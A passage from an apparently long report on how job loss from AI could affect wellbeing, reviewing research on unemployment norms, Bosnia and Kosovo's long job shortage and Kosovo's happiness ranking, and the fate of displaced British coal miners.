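Guaranteed jobs would be harder to create if AI could do the same work better and almost for free. A carpenter who knows the workshop exists to keep people busy may get a structured day from it but little respect. Helping elderly neighbours would probably remain worthwhile for longer, because many of them would want help from a person.

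### When most adults have no job

Of these cases, the refugee camps come closest to almost total job loss. Only 11% of the participants had worked in the month before the experiment, yet a job still helped them a great deal. Evidently, having many jobless neighbours had not removed their need for work. But the refugees had fled only two years earlier, and most had presumably grown up expecting to earn a living. The job may also have been valuable because it was rare, and if everyone in the block had received one, it might have done less for each person's standing in the family.

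The German retirement study suggests that society could instead change what it expects of people without jobs. If a government offered displaced workers in their fifties a secure pension, many would probably recover much of their satisfaction. It is less clear that this would work for a 35-year-old, because people accept pensioners partly for their age and past work. Hetschko and colleagues also point out that retirement helps only those who accept that they have retired.

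If AI displaces only some workers, the evidence favours offering both an adequate income and a real job, particularly to the long-term unemployed. A job guarantee can then be small and voluntary, and ordinary employers can hire some of the participants. If AI displaces nearly all workers, a government would have to invent work for most of the population or rely on the fading of the norm that people should work. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether that norm would fade.

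## Whether unemployment hurts less where it is common

If people without jobs suffer mainly because everyone around them has one, widespread job loss from AI might hurt each person less than scattered layoffs do. Economists have tested this idea by comparing European regions with high and low unemployment. Early studies supported it for men, but several later ones found no such effect, or found that unemployment hurts more where it is common.

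### Less stigma, worse prospects

The social norm of working may weaken when many people are unemployed, so that each of them faces less disapproval. *Unemployment as a Social Norm in Germany* (Clark, Knabe and Rätzel, 2009) cites older research suggesting that unemployed people made social contacts more easily where others were also out of work, and that they thought less badly of themselves when they could blame an outside cause.

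High unemployment also makes it harder to find a job. More people compete for each vacancy, and someone who has been searching for months has less reason to expect to find work. Survey data usually show only the net result of these opposing effects. The relief may be limited, since most families in Marienthal were resigned even though most of their neighbours were also out of work.

### The standard model

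Most of these studies use some version of the same equation:

life satisfaction = a + b·U + c·R + d·(U × R)

- **a** is the person effect, meaning how satisfied this person usually is.
- **U** is 1 if the person is unemployed and 0 if they have a job, and **b** is the effect of their own unemployment.
- **R** is the regional unemployment rate in percent, and **c** is the effect of each percentage point on people with jobs.
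- **d** is the change in the effect of a person's own unemployment with each extra percentage point.

The difference in satisfaction between being unemployed and having a job is therefore b + d·R. Since b is negative, a positive d narrows the gap as unemployment rises, and the gap closes when R reaches −b/d.

Suppose that a is 7.5, b is −1, c is −0.03 and d is 0.02. These numbers are invented.

| Regional unemployment rate | Satisfaction with a job | Satisfaction without a job | Gap |
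|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.35 | 6.45 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 6.90 | 6.30 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |

At 50% unemployment, d cancels b, and the satisfaction gap between employed and unemployed people closes. But both groups are less satisfied than they were at 5%, and the gap has closed only because employed people have lost more. A narrower gap is therefore not evidence that unemployed people feel better. They would gain from higher unemployment only if d were larger than the harm measured by c.

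### Evidence that the gap narrows

The best-known study, Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), used a British survey in which the same people are interviewed every year. It measured mental distress with the General Health Questionnaire, not life satisfaction. The gap in distress between employed and unemployed people was smaller in regions with more unemployment, although in comparisons of the same people over time this held only for men. Unemployed men were also less distressed if someone else in the household was out of work. Clark concluded that unemployment always hurts, but less "when there are more unemployed people around".

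Clark and two colleagues then found a similar pattern in Germany between 1984 and 2006, again only for men. Their estimates imply that the gap for men would close at a regional unemployment rate of about 45% or 78%, depending on the statistical method. For women, the gap widened as unemployment rose.

German states are large, and people may compare themselves with others who live nearby. *Unemployment as a Social Norm Revisited* (Kunze and Suppa, 2016) therefore used unemployment rates for 403 counties. In 2009, North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that includes the Ruhr, had an average rate of 8.9%, but its counties ranged from 4.4% to 15.1%. The gap for men narrowed as county unemployment rose, but so slowly that it would close only at an unemployment rate of about 98%.

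The effect also depended on age. The gap narrowed most for men aged 56 to 64, and for them it would close at roughly 45%. It did not narrow for men aged 25 or under, and it widened for women of that age. Kunze and Suppa suggest that young people find it easier to build an identity outside work, for example in urban subcultures, so a weaker work norm helps them less. If so, a weaker norm would do little for the Americans in their early twenties whose employment has fallen most in jobs exposed to AI.

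### Evidence that it does not

Oesch and Lipps most directly challenge the idea that unemployment hurts less where it is common, in *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There is More of it Around?* They followed people in Germany from 1984 to 2010 and in Switzerland from 2000 to 2010. Unemployment rates ranged from 2.3% to 22.4% across German states, but only from 1.5% to 6.7% across Swiss regions. They found no such effect for men or women in either country, and unemployed women in Germany suffered more where unemployment was high. Between 2000 and 2005, average unemployment was below 6% in Bavaria and above 16% in Saxony, but people who lost their jobs became about 10% less satisfied in both states.

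People did not get used to being unemployed either. With household income held constant, they were almost as dissatisfied in later years of unemployment as in the first, and a second or third spell was no easier than the first. The German evidence is much stronger than the Swiss, because the German survey recorded 8,310 moves into unemployment and the Swiss one only 330. *A Note on Unhappiness and Unemployment Duration* (Clark, 2006) also found little sign that people get used to unemployment in three large European surveys.

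Hajdu and Hajdu (2020), in *Does the unemployment rate moderate the well-being disadvantage of the unemployed?*, cover more places and higher rates. They used 130,264 survey responses from 19 European countries between 2002 and 2017, with regional unemployment as high as 33.4%. They also corrected a weakness in the standard model, which assumes that regions differ in how much unemployment hurts only because their unemployment rates differ. If a region's generous benefits made joblessness easier to bear and also kept unemployment high, that model would wrongly attribute the smaller well-being gap between employed and unemployed people to high unemployment.

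Hajdu and Hajdu dealt with this by giving each region its own value of b, so they measured only how the gap changed as unemployment rose or fell within a region. The standard model showed almost no relationship between unemployment and the gap. In the corrected model, the gap in life satisfaction widened by 0.26 points, or about a quarter, for every ten-percentage-point rise in unemployment. The gap in happiness did not change significantly.

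They think poor job prospects explain the result, because the gap widened for unemployed people who were looking for work and hardly changed for those who were not. This evidence is only suggestive, since the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

### Measuring the norm itself

These findings do not show that the work norm is harmless. Hajdu and Hajdu argue that the unemployment rate is a poor measure of the norm, and studies that measure it more directly mostly support their argument.

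*The Social Norm to Work* (Roex and Rözer, 2017) uses surveys from 48 countries between 1990 and 2009. One question asked whether unemployed people should have to take any available job or lose their benefits, or should have the right to refuse a job they do not want. Roex and Rözer averaged each country's answers on a scale from 1 to 10, where a higher score means a stronger norm to work.

Each extra point on that scale widened the wellbeing gap for unemployed men by about 0.19 points. That amounts to a difference of 0.68 points between Estonia in 1990, which had the weakest norm, and Slovenia in 1992, which had the strongest. This is large given that unemployed men were on average about 0.8 points below men with full-time jobs. In a second, European survey, a stronger norm hurt men who had been unemployed for more than two years but made no clear difference to men unemployed for less time.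 The effects on women were weaker and less consistent.

This norm was only slightly weaker in countries with more unemployment. The correlation was −0.26, so differences in unemployment account for about 7% of the variation in the norm. Agreement with statements such as "work is a duty towards society", another common measure of the norm, was higher where unemployment was higher. Mass unemployment therefore does not reliably weaken the norm.

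The choice of measure matters, however. Howley and Knight describe a 45-country study that used the second measure and found that a strong norm reduced the wellbeing of retirees and disabled men who did not work, but not that of the unemployed. One possible reason is that people without jobs in countries with a strong norm may prefer to call themselves retired or disabled rather than unemployed.

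Chadi (2011), in *Regional Unemployment and Norm-Induced Effects on Life Satisfaction*, tried to separate the effect of the norm from that of job prospects within Germany. About half of the unemployed people in the data lived in households that received means-tested benefits, as did some people with low-paid jobs. Chadi treated living on these benefits as breaking the norm and estimated its effect separately from that of unemployment. Chadi measured the norm's strength in each state by the share of people in such households, opinions about social security, and church attendance.

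Both effects appeared. Being unemployed lowered life satisfaction by about 0.4 points where the unemployment rate was 4% and by more than 0.6 where it was 20%. Living on benefits lowered it by almost 0.3 points in Bavaria, where few people did so, but did not lower it in Bremen, where many did. The measures of the norm are rough, and the share of people on benefits partly reflects how poor a state is. But the results suggest how stigma can weaken in a depressed region while unemployment still hurts more there overall.

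### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Place and period | Gap for men as unemployment rises | Gap for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Britain, 1990s | Narrows | No clear change |
| Clark and colleagues | Germany, 1984–2006 | Narrows | Widens |
| Kunze and Suppa | German counties, 1998–2012 | Narrows slightly | Widens |
| Oesch and Lipps | Germany, 1984–2010 | No clear change | Widens |
| Oesch and Lipps | Switzerland, 2000–2010 | No clear change | No clear change |
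| Chadi | Germany, 1999–2009 | Widens (both sexes combined) | – |
| Hajdu and Hajdu | 19 European countries, 2002–2017 | Widens (both sexes combined) | – |

All the German studies use the same survey, so differences between countries can't explain why they disagree. But they cover different years and differ in whom they include. Oesch and Lipps, for example, included only people who had a job when first interviewed. They also put workers who were about to lose their jobs in a separate group, because satisfaction starts to fall before the job ends. The effects are small enough that these choices can determine whether a result is statistically significant.

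Who is unemployed also changes with the economy. In a boom, the unemployed are more often people with poor health or few skills. In a slump, healthier and better-qualified workers lose their jobs too, which raises the average wellbeing of the unemployed even if no individual feels better. This can make unemployment seem to hurt less where it is common, especially in studies that don't follow the same people over time.

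Hajdu and Hajdu's result deserves the most weight for the net effect, because it covers far more countries than the other studies in the table and corrects a known bias. But their survey interviewed different people in each round, so they can't remove fixed differences in temperament as the German studies do. It remains plausible that unemployment hurts older men somewhat less where it is common, but none of these studies found such an effect for women.

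### People who still have jobs

High unemployment also harms people who keep their jobs. *Why Does Unemployment Hurt the Employed?* (Luechinger, Meier and Stutzer, 2008) studied workers in western Germany between 1984 and 2004. Private-sector employees' satisfaction was 0.56 points lower at the highest regional unemployment rate, almost 20%, than at the lowest, around 4%. The researchers compare this difference to the effect of becoming unemployed oneself. People with jobs far outnumber the unemployed, so they may bear much of the total harm from high unemployment.

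To find out why, Luechinger and colleagues compared workers with different levels of job security. If crime or higher taxes were to blame, everyone in a region should be affected equally. But public-sector employees lost about a third less satisfaction than private employees, and civil servants, whom the state can dismiss only after a serious criminal conviction, lost none. Fear for one's own job and income is therefore the most likely cause. The study can't show whether a guaranteed income would remove that fear as well as a guaranteed job does, because civil servants have both.

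Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2010), in *Boon or bane?*, found that the effect of regional unemployment on men's wellbeing depended more on their job prospects than on whether they had a job. High regional unemployment strongly reduced the wellbeing of men with good prospects, employed or not. Men in insecure jobs and unemployed men with poor prospects suffered less, and some may even have felt better. In an AI transition, professionals who had always assumed they could find another job might therefore suffer a large drop in wellbeing while still employed.

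### From regional unemployment to broad displacement

Chan and colleagues are more optimistic than this evidence justifies about unemployment hurting less where it is common. They suggest that if all of society stopped working, expectations could change and having no job could do less psychological harm. They rely on Clark's British study for the effect of other people's unemployment. But they also note that deaths after job loss rise more where local unemployment is high, as the Danish closure study found, and that work norms will probably persist if AI displaces only some workers.

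Their broader point about norms has better support. They cite an analysis of 29 studies which found that unemployment hurts more in countries with a stronger work norm, and this agrees with Roex and Rözer's result for men. But this doesn't mean the norm will fade by itself as jobs disappear. Governments might have to weaken it deliberately, for example by no longer making people apply for jobs that don't exist.

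None of these studies can show what would happen if most adults had no job. Even at a regional unemployment rate of 33.4%, the highest in any of them, people with jobs outnumber the unemployed by two to one. In most of the models, each extra percentage point of unemployment has the same effect, but a norm might hold until half the population breaks it and then collapse. The unemployed people in these surveys also lived in countries where most adults worked and they could still hope to find a job. Kosovo, where life satisfaction is high although most people of working age have no job, is a closer comparison than any of these regions.

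## Living for decades with few jobs: Bosnia and Kosovo

Bosnia and Kosovo have been short of jobs since the last years of Yugoslavia, so people now in their thirties have never lived in an economy with enough work. Few places are closer to what widespread job loss from AI might be like after several decades. Kosovo still ranks 16th of 147 countries in the 2026 World Happiness Report, one place above Germany. This may not show that people can live well with very little paid work, because most middle-aged men in Kosovo have jobs, many families rely on relatives who work abroad, and another survey gives Kosovo a much lower score.

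### Why unemployment fell

Unemployment in Kosovo was already above 55% in 1987. Hromadzic's *Only When the Spider Web Becomes Too Heavy* cites an official rate of 43.3% for Bosnia in 2011. By 2023, the average unemployment rate for the six Western Balkan economies, which also include Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia, had fallen to 11.3%, the lowest on record, according to the *Western Balkans Labor Market Brief 2023* (2025) by the Vienna research institute wiiw and the World Bank. Their average employment rate was 59%, compared with 70% in the European Union. Kosovo's was still only 38.6% in 2024.

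Unemployment can fall because people find jobs, because they leave the country, or because statisticians change how they count. Changes in counting make the long decline hard to measure. The Kosovo Agency of Statistics ran its survey every year from 2001 to 2009 and resumed it in 2012 with a new questionnaire and sample, so the older and newer figures are not strictly comparable. Bosnia held no census between 1991 and 2013. Jansen (2015), in *Yearnings in the Meantime*, recalls that the secretary who kept population records in one Sarajevo suburb suspected they were wrong by about a third, but could not say whether they were too high or too low.

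Informal work probably inflated Bosnia's official unemployment rate too. In Novi Grad, the municipality that includes this suburb, about 16% of residents had official jobs in 2007–08 and 14% were registered as unemployed, which gives an unemployment rate of 47%. *Why Western Balkan labour markets are different* (Vidovic, 2018) puts informal work at close to 30% of all employment in Bosnia. If that share held in Novi Grad, another 7% of residents had informal jobs. If all of them had also registered as unemployed, the true rate would have been about 24%. Probably not all of them had, but counting informal workers as unemployed could still have raised the official rate a lot.

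Emigration also lowered unemployment. Ruer and Vujanović (2025) report in *Migration flows from the Western Balkans to Germany* that the region's population fell from 20.3 million in 1990 to 16.7 million in 2023, partly because deaths outnumbered births. If the working-age population fell by the same proportion and none of those who left had been working, an employment rate of about 49% would rise to 59% without any new jobs. Many emigrants did give up jobs, so the actual effect must be smaller.

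Employers have also created jobs. Kosovo's employment rate rose by 2.3 points between 2023 and 2024. Emigration alone could explain this only if about 6% of the working-age population had left in one year, none of them workers. However, the agency took its 2024 population figures from a new census, so the new baseline may explain part of the rise. Rising pay is further evidence that workers became scarcer. Average gross wages in the region rose by 16% in 2023, while prices rose by 9%. Take-home pay after inflation grew fastest in Kosovo, followed by Bosnia and North Macedonia.

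In 2023, 63% of the region's unemployed had been without work for more than a year. Youth unemployment in the region averaged about 38% in 2017, more than twice the EU figure. In Kosovo, the youth rate was 19.5% in 2024, and 31.4% of all Kosovars aged 15 to 24 were neither working nor in education or training.

### Who has a job in Kosovo

Most working-age people in Kosovo have no job, but 73% of men aged 35 to 44 have one, compared with 29% of women the same age. A father in his forties therefore still normally earns a steady income. This makes Kosovo a weaker model for AI-driven job loss than its overall employment rate suggests. If AI displaced most workers, those men would lose their jobs too, and many households would have no earner.

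Tradition is one reason so few women work. Vidovic also lists caring for children and older relatives, and a lack of childcare in rural areas. But tradition can't be the whole explanation, because 64% of Kosovar women with a university-level education have jobs, compared with about 20% of those who finished secondary school and 5% of those with only primary schooling. Many women would probably work if they could get the better jobs available to graduates, although women who want a career may also be more likely to study.

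Having a job in Kosovo often doesn't bring security. Only 43.5% of workers have a permanent contract, so at most about one working-age adult in six has a permanent job. Most employees take home between €400 and €500 a month. About one resident in four works, so each worker supports almost three other people on average.

### How households get by

Families manage by combining several small incomes. Jansen collected figures from 2007–08 for Novi Grad and the wider Federation, one of the two units that make up Bosnia. He warns that the official statistics behind them are unreliable.

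| Monthly income or cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average official take-home wage | €412 |
| Average pension | €173 |
| Minimum pension, which half of pensioners received | €144 |
| Unemployment benefit, which few of the unemployed received | about €153 |
| Allowance for a fully disabled war veteran | €411 |
| Food and toiletries for a family of four, official estimate | €270 |
| Wider household costs, unofficial estimate | about €767 |

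A household with one wage and one average pension had €585. That was enough for food, but well short of the unofficial estimate of what a family needed. Novi Grad had about as many pensioners as people with official jobs, so a grandparent's pension could be an important part of a family's income. Some veterans received generous war-related payments, but many people received none.

Informal work makes up for some of the missing jobs. Vidovic estimates that it accounts for about 23% of employment in Kosovo and 20% in North Macedonia. It is most common among young people and those with little education, and it pays less than registered work. High taxes on wages make it attractive to both employers and workers.

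In the countryside, people also grow food. One of Hromadzic's students wrote that villagers kept cows, pigs and sheep, grew fruit and vegetables, "and they survive, somehow". Serb refugees returned to their villages more readily than to the nearby town, partly because they could live off their land. Only a few people could still get the once-reliable public jobs in schools, hospitals and offices. The local wood factories paid wages three months late, and some fathers and sons cut and sold timber illegally. They told Hromadzic that they would be ashamed of this work in normal times.

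Remittances, the money that emigrants send home, are another important source of income. If a builder in Germany sent €250 a month (an invented sum) to parents in Kosovo, the money would be worth more than half a typical local wage. Vidovic reports that remittances are believed to discourage people from working, especially women. This may be true, but families also send someone abroad because there are no jobs at home, so low employment can also lead to remittances.

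### What "waiting" means

Hromadzic spent the last four months of 2006 in a small town in north-western Bosnia, which she calls Bijelo Brdo, and the villages around it. In one village, three young men on a bench by the bus stop told her they had been there for more than two hours. When she jokingly asked whether they ever moved, one answered, "only when the spider web becomes too heavy".

The school cleaner then took her home, where the cleaner's 20-year-old son was lying on the sofa, smoking. He had been waiting several months for a cousin to send him papers for a truck-driving job in Germany. When asked what he would do for the rest of the day, he said "just the same".

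Hromadzic calls this "the social life of waiting". She argues that these young people had withdrawn from a country they thought offered them nothing and were saving their energy for a life elsewhere, so they were not simply apathetic. Most families in Marienthal had stopped making plans, whereas the young man on the sofa had a plan but could do little to speed it up.

The distinction is useful, but the evidence can't show how many people were waiting in this sense. Hromadzic describes a single visit to the village, and someone who has waited for months may be losing hope without admitting it to a visitor. As in Marienthal, the men were more idle than the women. Around a dozen women were working in the fields and at home, while small groups of men drank in the two cafés.

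Joblessness also affected teenagers who had not yet looked for work. Hromadzic asked sixty students, mostly aged about 16, to write what Bosnia meant to them. Nearly all mentioned beautiful countryside and a healthy life, but also ethnic hatred, corruption, unemployment and poverty. One girl wrote that many people thought about suicide because they had no work. Other students saw little point in qualifications, since employers hired people with connections. Some village boys had already left school because their families could not pay the bus fare.

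Jansen studied people who had more to lose. He lived in Dobrinja, an estate of apartment blocks on the edge of Sarajevo, for about a year between 2008 and 2010, and interviewed forty people who had moved there in the 1970s or 1980s. People repeatedly told him they just wanted "a normal life", by which they meant modest things such as a reliable wage, decent schools and health care, and a pension.

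Few people in Dobrinja were hungry, but they compared their lives with life in Western Europe and in Yugoslavia. Before the war, at least one member of almost every household Jansen studied had held a permanent job, which usually came with a flat and often paid more than they could earn now. They rarely mentioned that Yugoslavia had also had high unemployment and inflation in its last years, so they probably remembered it as better than it was. Above all, they missed a predictable life, which fits Fryer's emphasis on being able to plan. But they also missed institutions that worked, and believed a normal life needed "a normal state".

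Emigration changes life for those who stay. For *When the "People" Leave*, Kurtović (2020) did fieldwork in a Bosnian town that had lost its industry and was losing its residents. People there linked the new departures to the wartime expulsions and to the economic restructuring that had taken away their livelihoods. A departure that helps one family can therefore make its neighbours feel that the town is being emptied again.

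### War, division and weak government

Nobody can say how much of this distress came from joblessness, because the war had destroyed homes as well as jobs and left people with grief and fear that a job would not have removed. The Bosnian army had burned the young men's village in 1995, and its Serb residents had spent years as refugees before returning. In 2006 the textile factory was still in ruins. In Bijelo Brdo, Serbs and Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) worked together but drank coffee in separate cafés.

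Poor government did separate harm by discouraging investment, delaying wages and pensions, and giving people reasons to leave even when they had work. North Macedonia had only a brief armed conflict, in 2001, but its people now rate their lives lower than Bosnians rate theirs. This is weak evidence that war alone does not determine how satisfied people are decades later, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

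The interviews from Dobrinja and the essays from Bijelo Brdo are most useful for showing how people spend long periods of uncertainty. They can't show how joblessness would affect a peaceful country with a competent government.

### Kosovo's place in the happiness ranking

The ranking comes from *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the second chapter of the World Happiness Report. The polling company Gallup interviews around 1,000 people in each country every year. It asks them to picture a ladder, with the best possible life for them at 10 and the worst at 0, and to say where they stand. Kosovo averaged 6.91 for 2023–25, Germany 6.88 and the United States 6.82. Allowing for sampling error, Kosovo's true rank is probably between 9th and 26th, so chance alone can't explain why it is so high.

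The choice of survey matters more. Euronews Albania's *Eurostat* gives results from the EU's statistical office, which measures life satisfaction separately.

| | Gallup ladder, 2023–25 | World rank | Eurostat life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 6.9 | 16 | 6.0 (2020) |
| Serbia | 6.7 | 30 | 6.1 (2022) |
| Bosnia | 6.4 | 47 | – |
| Montenegro | 6.1 | 60 | 5.8 (2022) |
| North Macedonia | 5.7 | 82 | 6.0 (2020) |

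Kosovo is 1.2 points above North Macedonia in Gallup's data but level with it in Eurostat's. The pandemic may have lowered the Eurostat figures, which date from its first year, but it should have affected both countries. Kosovo was also well below the EU average, which was 7.2 in 2021. The evidence that Kosovars are reasonably satisfied is therefore fairly good, but the claim that they are among the happiest people in the world depends on one survey.

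#### Youth and family

Kosovo is one of the youngest societies in Europe. Paçarizi, in *Why are Kosovars happy?*, reports that 45.3% of its people are under 30 and that its young people are the happiest in the Balkans. Kosovo's young population can explain only a little of the gap. If people under 30 rated their lives one point higher than everyone else, and their share of the adults surveyed were 15 percentage points higher in Kosovo than in North Macedonia, the age difference would add only 0.15 points to Kosovo's average.

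Paçarizi also points to large families and shared meals. Across countries, Helliwell and colleagues find that people rate their lives higher where more people have someone to count on in trouble. In their model, raising that share by about seven percentage points goes with the same gain in satisfaction as doubling national income per person. Strong families could therefore make up for a lot of poverty. But Albania, which shares Kosovo's main language and many of its family customs, scores only 5.7, so family ties don't explain why Kosovo stands out.

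#### Money from abroad

Kosovar families are better off than national output suggests, because it excludes remittances. But if remittances raised incomes by a quarter, the model of Helliwell and colleagues would predict a gain of only about 0.07 points. The real benefit may be larger, since a relative abroad also offers security and a possible chance to emigrate. However, Bosnia and Albania also have many emigrants, and both score lower than Kosovo.

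#### Independence and the past

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and pride in the new state may make people more satisfied with their lives. The country's most trusted institution is its security force, which 87.4% of people trust, according to KosovaPress' *Qytetarët u besojnë institucioneve, por ankohen për papunësi e paga të ulta* (2026). That trust is consistent with pride in the state, but it doesn't show that pride makes people more satisfied.

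Kosovars may also be comparing their lives with a worse past. People in Dobrinja remembered good jobs and new flats, while many older Kosovars remember mass unemployment followed by war. This is a plausible reason why Kosovo scores higher than Bosnia, but none of these surveys tests it.

#### A wider rise in satisfaction

Life satisfaction has risen across much of formerly communist Europe. bne IntelliNews' *EBRD survey reveals surprising surge in life satisfaction in Emerging Europe* reports that people there used to be less satisfied than people in Germany and Italy, even allowing for national income, but that this gap has disappeared. Kosovo's high score partly reflects this wider trend, which has little to do with joblessness.

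Bosnia's ladder score rose by at least one point between 2006–10 and 2023–25, one of the five largest gains of any country. Its average must therefore have been below about 5.4 when Hromadzic and Jansen did their fieldwork. Bosnians were not content with too few jobs then, and they became more satisfied as unemployment fell and wages rose. But the war also grew more distant and incomes rose generally over the same years, so jobs may not have caused the improvement.

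### The unemployed within the average

A country's average life rating can be high even if its unemployed people are suffering a great deal. Only about 4% of Kosovars aged 15 or over count as unemployed. If each of them rated their life two points lower because they were unemployed, the national average would fall by 0.08 points.

Eurofound's *Quality of life in the Western Balkans and Türkiye in 2024* (2026) uses a survey of seven countries, including Bosnia, Kosovo and North Macedonia. It found significant differences between groups of people on many measures of quality of life, and stresses the importance of financial stability. In the 2026 survey that KosovaPress describes, 49.9% of respondents in Kosovo named unemployment as a serious concern, more than named any other problem.

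The average is more informative about the much larger group of people who have no job and are not looking for one. About a third of Kosovars aged 15 or over have a job. Even if all of these workers were as satisfied as the average Finn, who gives 7.8, everyone else would have to average about 6.5, close to Spain's national average, to produce Kosovo's score. Unless Gallup's figures are badly wrong, most Kosovars without jobs are not miserable.

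But this group consists largely of students, pensioners and women who run a household, and their families and neighbours do not expect them to have a job. Like the German retirees, they can live without paid work and keep their social standing. A 40-year-old man who loses his job has no such role to take up, and in Kosovo most men his age still work. The country's high score is therefore weak evidence of how displaced workers would feel.

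### If there were nowhere to go

Many families in Bosnia and Kosovo cope with a shortage of jobs at home because other countries have jobs. In a 2026 survey, 29% of people in the Western Balkans said they were considering moving abroad to live and work (Sarajevo Times, *RCC Survey*, 2026). Since late 2015, Germany has let people from the region who have a job offer take almost any job, even if they speak no German and have no formal qualifications. In 2024, it doubled the annual limit on these permits to 50,000. The number of Western Balkan citizens working in Germany grew by 149% between 2015 and 2024, and it kept growing while the German economy shrank in 2023 and 2024.

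AI might not close this route quickly. Ruer and Vujanović report that 18% of these workers are in construction, while others drive trucks or care for patients. AI currently threatens office work more than most of these jobs. But if AI displaced workers broadly, Germans who had lost office jobs might apply for them too. The authorities can grant a permit only if no suitable worker already in Germany is available, so they could start refusing permits without a change in the law.

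Families at home would then lose some of their remittances, and emigrants who lost their jobs might return to towns with no work for them. Some people would probably still try to leave. Before Germany opened its legal route, many sought asylum instead. Applications from the region reached 120,000 in 2015, then fell to about 5,000 a year in 2018–22.

The young man on the sofa could put up with months of doing nothing because he expected to be driving a truck in Germany afterwards. If jobs disappeared everywhere, young people in a rich country would have no such job to wait for, even if the country replaced lost wages by taxing AI profits.

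## Whether workers and towns recovered after coal

Miners who lost their jobs in Britain and the United States had much better prospects than people in Bosnia or Kosovo, because they lived in rich countries that were creating work elsewhere. Those who expect markets to absorb job losses from AI predict that displaced workers will move, retrain, or be hired by employers who come for the cheaper labour. Hanson (2023), in *Local Labor Market Impacts of the Energy Transition*, accepts this logic but points out that new employers rarely close the gap between regions with high and low unemployment. Jobs eventually returned to many coal regions, but they often went to people other than the former miners.

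### What British miners lost

British coal mining peaked in 1913 with 1.1 million miners, then declined for most of the century. It still employed 237,000 people in 1980 (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, *The State of the Coalfields 2024*). In 1985 the miners lost a year-long strike against pit closures, and the government began to withdraw its subsidies. A third of the mines closed within two years. By 1994 only 26 of more than 200 mines remained, and about 90% of the workforce had gone.

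*Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) measures what miners lost when they left the industry. It follows 2,152 miners who left for good between 1979 and 1995. All were aged 25 to 55 and had worked for the same employer for at least two years. The paper compares them with manual workers in manufacturing of similar age, pay, hours and location.

| Miners included | Earnings loss after one year | Earnings loss after fifteen years | Total loss, in years of former pay |
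|---|---|---|---|
| Those in a new job | 40% | 20% | 3.9 |
| Those with some earnings within four years | 80% | 10–20% | 4.0 |
| All, counting missing earnings as zero | 90% | 30% | 6.0 |

Most of the miners must have had no recorded earnings a year after leaving, since those in new jobs had lost only 40% of their pay. The last row is probably too pessimistic because the data leave out self-employed people, so a miner who set up as a builder counts as earning nothing. The middle row is too optimistic because it excludes everyone who took more than four years to find a job or never found one.

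Even the lower estimate is unusually large. In an American study that Rud and colleagues cite, displaced workers lost about 1.7 years of pay over two decades. The miners lost four to six years of pay in a shorter period, or up to about £100,000 each in 2000 prices. The comparison workers were not in a safe industry either, and they stayed in the comparison even if they lost their jobs.

Miners who found new jobs still lost almost four years' pay, even though they were probably more employable than those who didn't. One likely reason is that their skills were of little use elsewhere. But mining had also paid well because it was dangerous and had a strong union, and Rud and colleagues can't tell how much each cause contributed. Retraining can replace lost skills but not the extra pay that came from danger or a union. Professionals displaced by AI could likewise find work quickly and still earn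 much less for the rest of their careers, if their old pay depended on expertise that AI had made cheap.

Losses in Germany's current coal phase-out look much smaller. *Earnings lost in the green transition* (Triantafyllou, 2026) found that annual earnings fell by 8.6% among affected workers, nearly all of whom worked in power generation, not mining. However, that average includes people who kept their jobs, whereas the British study covers only miners who had left. The comparison therefore can't show how much Germany gained from closing its mines more slowly, as it did in the Ruhr.

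### From unemployment to sickness benefits

Unemployment in the British coalfields rose after the mines closed and then fell, although many of the miners had not found work. Beatty, Fothergill and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Real Level of Unemployment 2022* how such people drop out of the unemployment figures.

1. A pit closes, and a miner with a bad back loses a job he had been able to do.
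2. He qualifies for an incapacity benefit, which often pays a little more than unemployment benefit and does not require him to look for work.
3. Nobody can claim both benefits, so he does not appear in the count of unemployment claimants. He is not looking for work either, so the official survey classes him as inactive.
4. Healthier miners compete for the remaining jobs in the area. Less healthy people who never worked in a mine lose out to them and move onto sickness benefits too.

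The number of people out of work on these benefits in Britain rose from about 750,000 at the end of the 1970s to around 2.5 million in the early 2000s. Worsening health can't explain the rise, because general health was slowly improving. Nor had the benefits become more generous in real terms. Beatty and colleagues stress that the illnesses were real and the claims legitimate. A man with a bad back may keep working for years in his existing job, but if he loses it, no new employer may be willing to hire him.

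The effect was largest in the coalfields. Rud and colleagues cite research showing that only about 30% of people who were miners in 1981 had jobs ten years later, while around half said they were permanently sick or had retired early. Beatty and Fothergill's early estimate, reported by Times Higher Education, was that real male unemployment in pit villages was perhaps 30%, when the official rate was 10–15%. By 2001, more than one in five working-age men in the coalfields were economically inactive, twice the share in 1981, according to Channel 4. Fothergill told the broadcaster that Britain had stopped subsidising industry but was "paying to keep people on benefit instead".

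Beatty and colleagues estimate hidden unemployment today by starting with the share of people on incapacity benefits in parts of southern England where almost everyone who wants a job has one. They add an allowance for poorer health in other districts and count any claims above that level as hidden unemployment. As an invented example, suppose 3% of working-age people claim in the south, and a former mining district's poorer health would explain another 5%. If 12% of people there claim, the researchers would count the remaining 4% as hidden unemployed.

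The method puts hidden unemployment in Britain in 2022 at 790,000 people, just under a third of everyone on incapacity benefits. Adding people on unemployment benefits brings the total to 2.3 million, compared with an official survey figure of 1.3 million.

The result depends heavily on the allowance for health. If losing work made people ill, the method counts them as sick rather than as hidden unemployed, so it misses some of the harm joblessness caused. But it may overstate how many people could start work soon. Most of the hidden unemployed have given up on finding a suitable job, and someone who has been ill and out of work for twenty years may not be able to take one.

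### The British coalfields today

About 5.7 million people live in the former coalfields. Almost all the surviving miners have reached pension age, so figures for working-age people now cover their children, their neighbours and people who moved in later.

| | Former coalfields | Large regional cities | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs per 100 working-age residents, 2022 | 57 | 88 | 75 |
| Unemployment rate, 2023 | 3.7% | 4.4% | 3.8% |
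| Employment rate excluding students, 2023 | 77.4% | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| Working-age people on incapacity benefits, 2023 | 11.3% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| Residents in bad or very bad health, 2021 (England and Wales) | 7.1% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Working-age people with degree-level qualifications, 2023 | 34% | 47% | 44% |
| Men's typical hourly pay, 2023 (national figure = 100) | 94 | 96 | 100 |

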